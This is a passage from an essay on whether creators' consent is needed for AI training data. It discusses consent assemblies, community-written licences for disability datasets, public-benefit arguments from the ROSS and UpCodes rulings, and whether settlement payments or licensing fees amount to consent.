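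A company could also object, correctly, that copying a model's outputs helps a rival build a substitute for it. Illustrators make the same complaint about image generators, so a company that relies on this reason should take their complaint seriously. In the ROSS case, the court considered ROSS's plan to replace Westlaw an important reason why the copying was unfair. According to Brinsa, the court also thought that ROSS's attempts to access Westlaw in breach of Westlaw's terms counted against ROSS, to the extent that good faith matters at all.

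A company that enforces such terms can't defend its training by saying that everything people can read is free to learn from. The inconsistency doesn't prove that training without consent is wrong, because the company could resolve it by dropping its own restrictions.

### Collective consent

When nobody can ask each person for consent, a group might agree to AI training on its members' behalf. Attribution norms are a partial precedent, since Threadless members watch for copies of one another's designs and punish copiers together. But they do this to protect designers' work, so the norms support collective protection more clearly than collective permission.

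Kyi and colleagues propose "consent assemblies", which would make these decisions in the way that citizens' assemblies have advised governments on subjects such as abortion in Ireland and climate change in France. An assembly would work like this:

1. A company or regulator submits a written request that explains what data it wants to use, why, and what effects this could have.
2. An organiser, perhaps a data protection authority, invites a random sample of people. Citizens' assemblies typically invite 10,000 to 30,000. The organiser then draws lots among those who volunteer, so that the members resemble the population in characteristics such as age and gender, and possibly in their attitudes to privacy. Most assemblies have between 30 and 200 members.
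3. The members learn about the proposal from the company, independent lawyers, technical experts and campaigners. This can take anything from a day to a few months.
4. They discuss it in small groups and all together, with a neutral facilitator. Ideally, they can also negotiate conditions with the company.
5. They accept the request, accept it with conditions or reject it. The assembly passes on only recommendations that at least 75% of its members support.
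6. If the technology or the law changes, the organiser convenes a new assembly with different members.

To illustrate this, Kyi and colleagues invented an assembly that considers whether online platforms may sell their users' old pictures to an AI start-up. In their scenario, the assembly says no because the users couldn't have foreseen generative AI when they accepted the platforms' terms. The researchers asked an expert on such assemblies to check that the procedure was realistic. The example is useful as a description of the process, but because its result is invented, it isn't evidence that the public would reject training on social media images.

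Real assemblies tend to reach agreement. Kyi and colleagues cite a study in which three-quarters of proposed policies had the support of more than 90% of members. They also cite assemblies held in collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI on what the public wants from AI. Members have time to learn and ask questions, so a misinformed majority is less of a worry with an assembly than with a poll.

An assembly is less effective at protecting minorities. If 2% of adults were professional illustrators, an assembly of 100 people would have about two. It might have none, since the usual rules exclude anyone with a personal or professional interest in the subject. Kyi and colleagues suggest separate assemblies for groups with particular concerns, whose decisions would apply to those groups. But to follow a decision by illustrators, a developer would need to know which pictures they made, and most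 datasets don't record this.

The 75% threshold could also leave the assembly without a recommendation. If 60 of 100 members voted to allow training, the existing opt-in or opt-out rule would still apply. Governments can usually decline an assembly's advice too, so a company that disliked the recommendation might ignore it unless a regulator enforced it.

### Licences that communities write

Some groups already have organisations that speak for them, so they don't need a random sample of the public. In *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) worked with three disability organisations that represent people with dwarfism or vision impairments. Image generators portray both groups especially badly, which gave the organisations a reason to supply better pictures. But they also had reason to be careful, because people have used AI to create fictitious influencers with Down syndrome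 who sell sexual content.

Each organisation built a dataset of 400 photos with descriptions. Choksi and colleagues interviewed the three project leads for about 90 minutes each and held a webinar on copyright and open data. The organisations then wrote their own licences by choosing and adapting clauses from Creative Commons. They could specify permitted uses, restrict particular industries, require safeguards and ask for respectful portrayal. The researchers found that this process made decisions about data easier to understand and closer to the organisations' values, but that concerns remained about monitoring how people use the photos.

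Conditions set by people who know the community and what has harmed it before come closer to how fans ask permission than a platform's terms do. An ordinary attribution condition wouldn't be enough for these people, because crediting the photographer under a degrading AI-generated picture does nothing for the person the picture resembles.

The approach has limits. The project leads made the final decisions, and only two of the three belonged to the community they represented, so a member could still disagree with the licence. The organisations also received money for their time, which many volunteer groups would not get. If thousands of communities wrote their own terms, developers would struggle to combine their datasets, which is one reason Creative Commons keeps its licences standard. Custom terms are most realistic for small collections that a developer particularly wants. Even then,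 as with CC signals, they may work only if the developer has to accept them to get the photos.

### Public benefit

Some collection may be worth allowing because everyone gains from it. Search engines, archives and medical research depend on copying that few individuals have approved. AO3's tolerance of search engines and academic research suggests that fan communities accept this to a degree.

Courts sometimes reach a similar conclusion. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* describes an April 2026 ruling by the court that later decided against ROSS. The court found that UpCodes, which runs a searchable database of building codes, had probably made fair use of copyrighted technical standards that were part of those codes. UpCodes copied the standards word for word, but did so to tell people what the law was. The standards' owner also hadn't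 proved that UpCodes was taking its business.

ROSS also argued for public benefit, saying that its search engine would widen access to the law. But ROSS could have written its own questions, whereas nobody can publish a building code without copying it. This suggests asking whether a project needs the particular works it takes. An image generator doesn't need the lighthouse drawing, so its developer could leave it out if the illustrator objected. The same is true of any one picture, but the generator does need a great many of them. Necessity therefore justifies using a large collection better than it justifies ignoring the people who ask to be left out.

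Attribution norms also show that benefiting others doesn't cancel what a person reusing a work owes to its maker. Someone who reposts a popular drawing may please thousands of people, but fans still expect them to name the artist. A developer can also describe almost any product as a public benefit, so the claim carries more weight when someone other than the developer has judged it.

### Shared returns

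People may accept a use they never approved if they share in what it earns. Attribution norms support this only indirectly. The anger at FanLib is evidence that people find one-sided profit unfair, but it doesn't show that paying them would have made the use fair.

The Anthropic settlement shows that most rights holders will take money after their work has been copied, but accepting payment isn't the same as consenting to the copying. If the $1.5 billion settlement were divided among the 5.85 billion images in LAION-5B, it would come to about 26 cents per image.

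Wührl and colleagues point out that a blanket licence can meet some financial aims without anyone tracing each work, but that creators who want a reputation need people to know what they made. A travel writer can't become known as an expert through an anonymous payment. Attribution norms are most relevant to reputation because they protect recognition.

Payment may not reach the creators. Wührl and colleagues note that publishers sometimes license work to AI companies without the creators' consent. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a hasty decision in the Google case could push Europe towards a licensing economy without settling the questions of creators' consent and revenue sharing. If a stock agency sold the lighthouse drawing for training and kept the fee, the developer would have paid, but the illustrator would have no more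 reason than before to accept the drawing's use.
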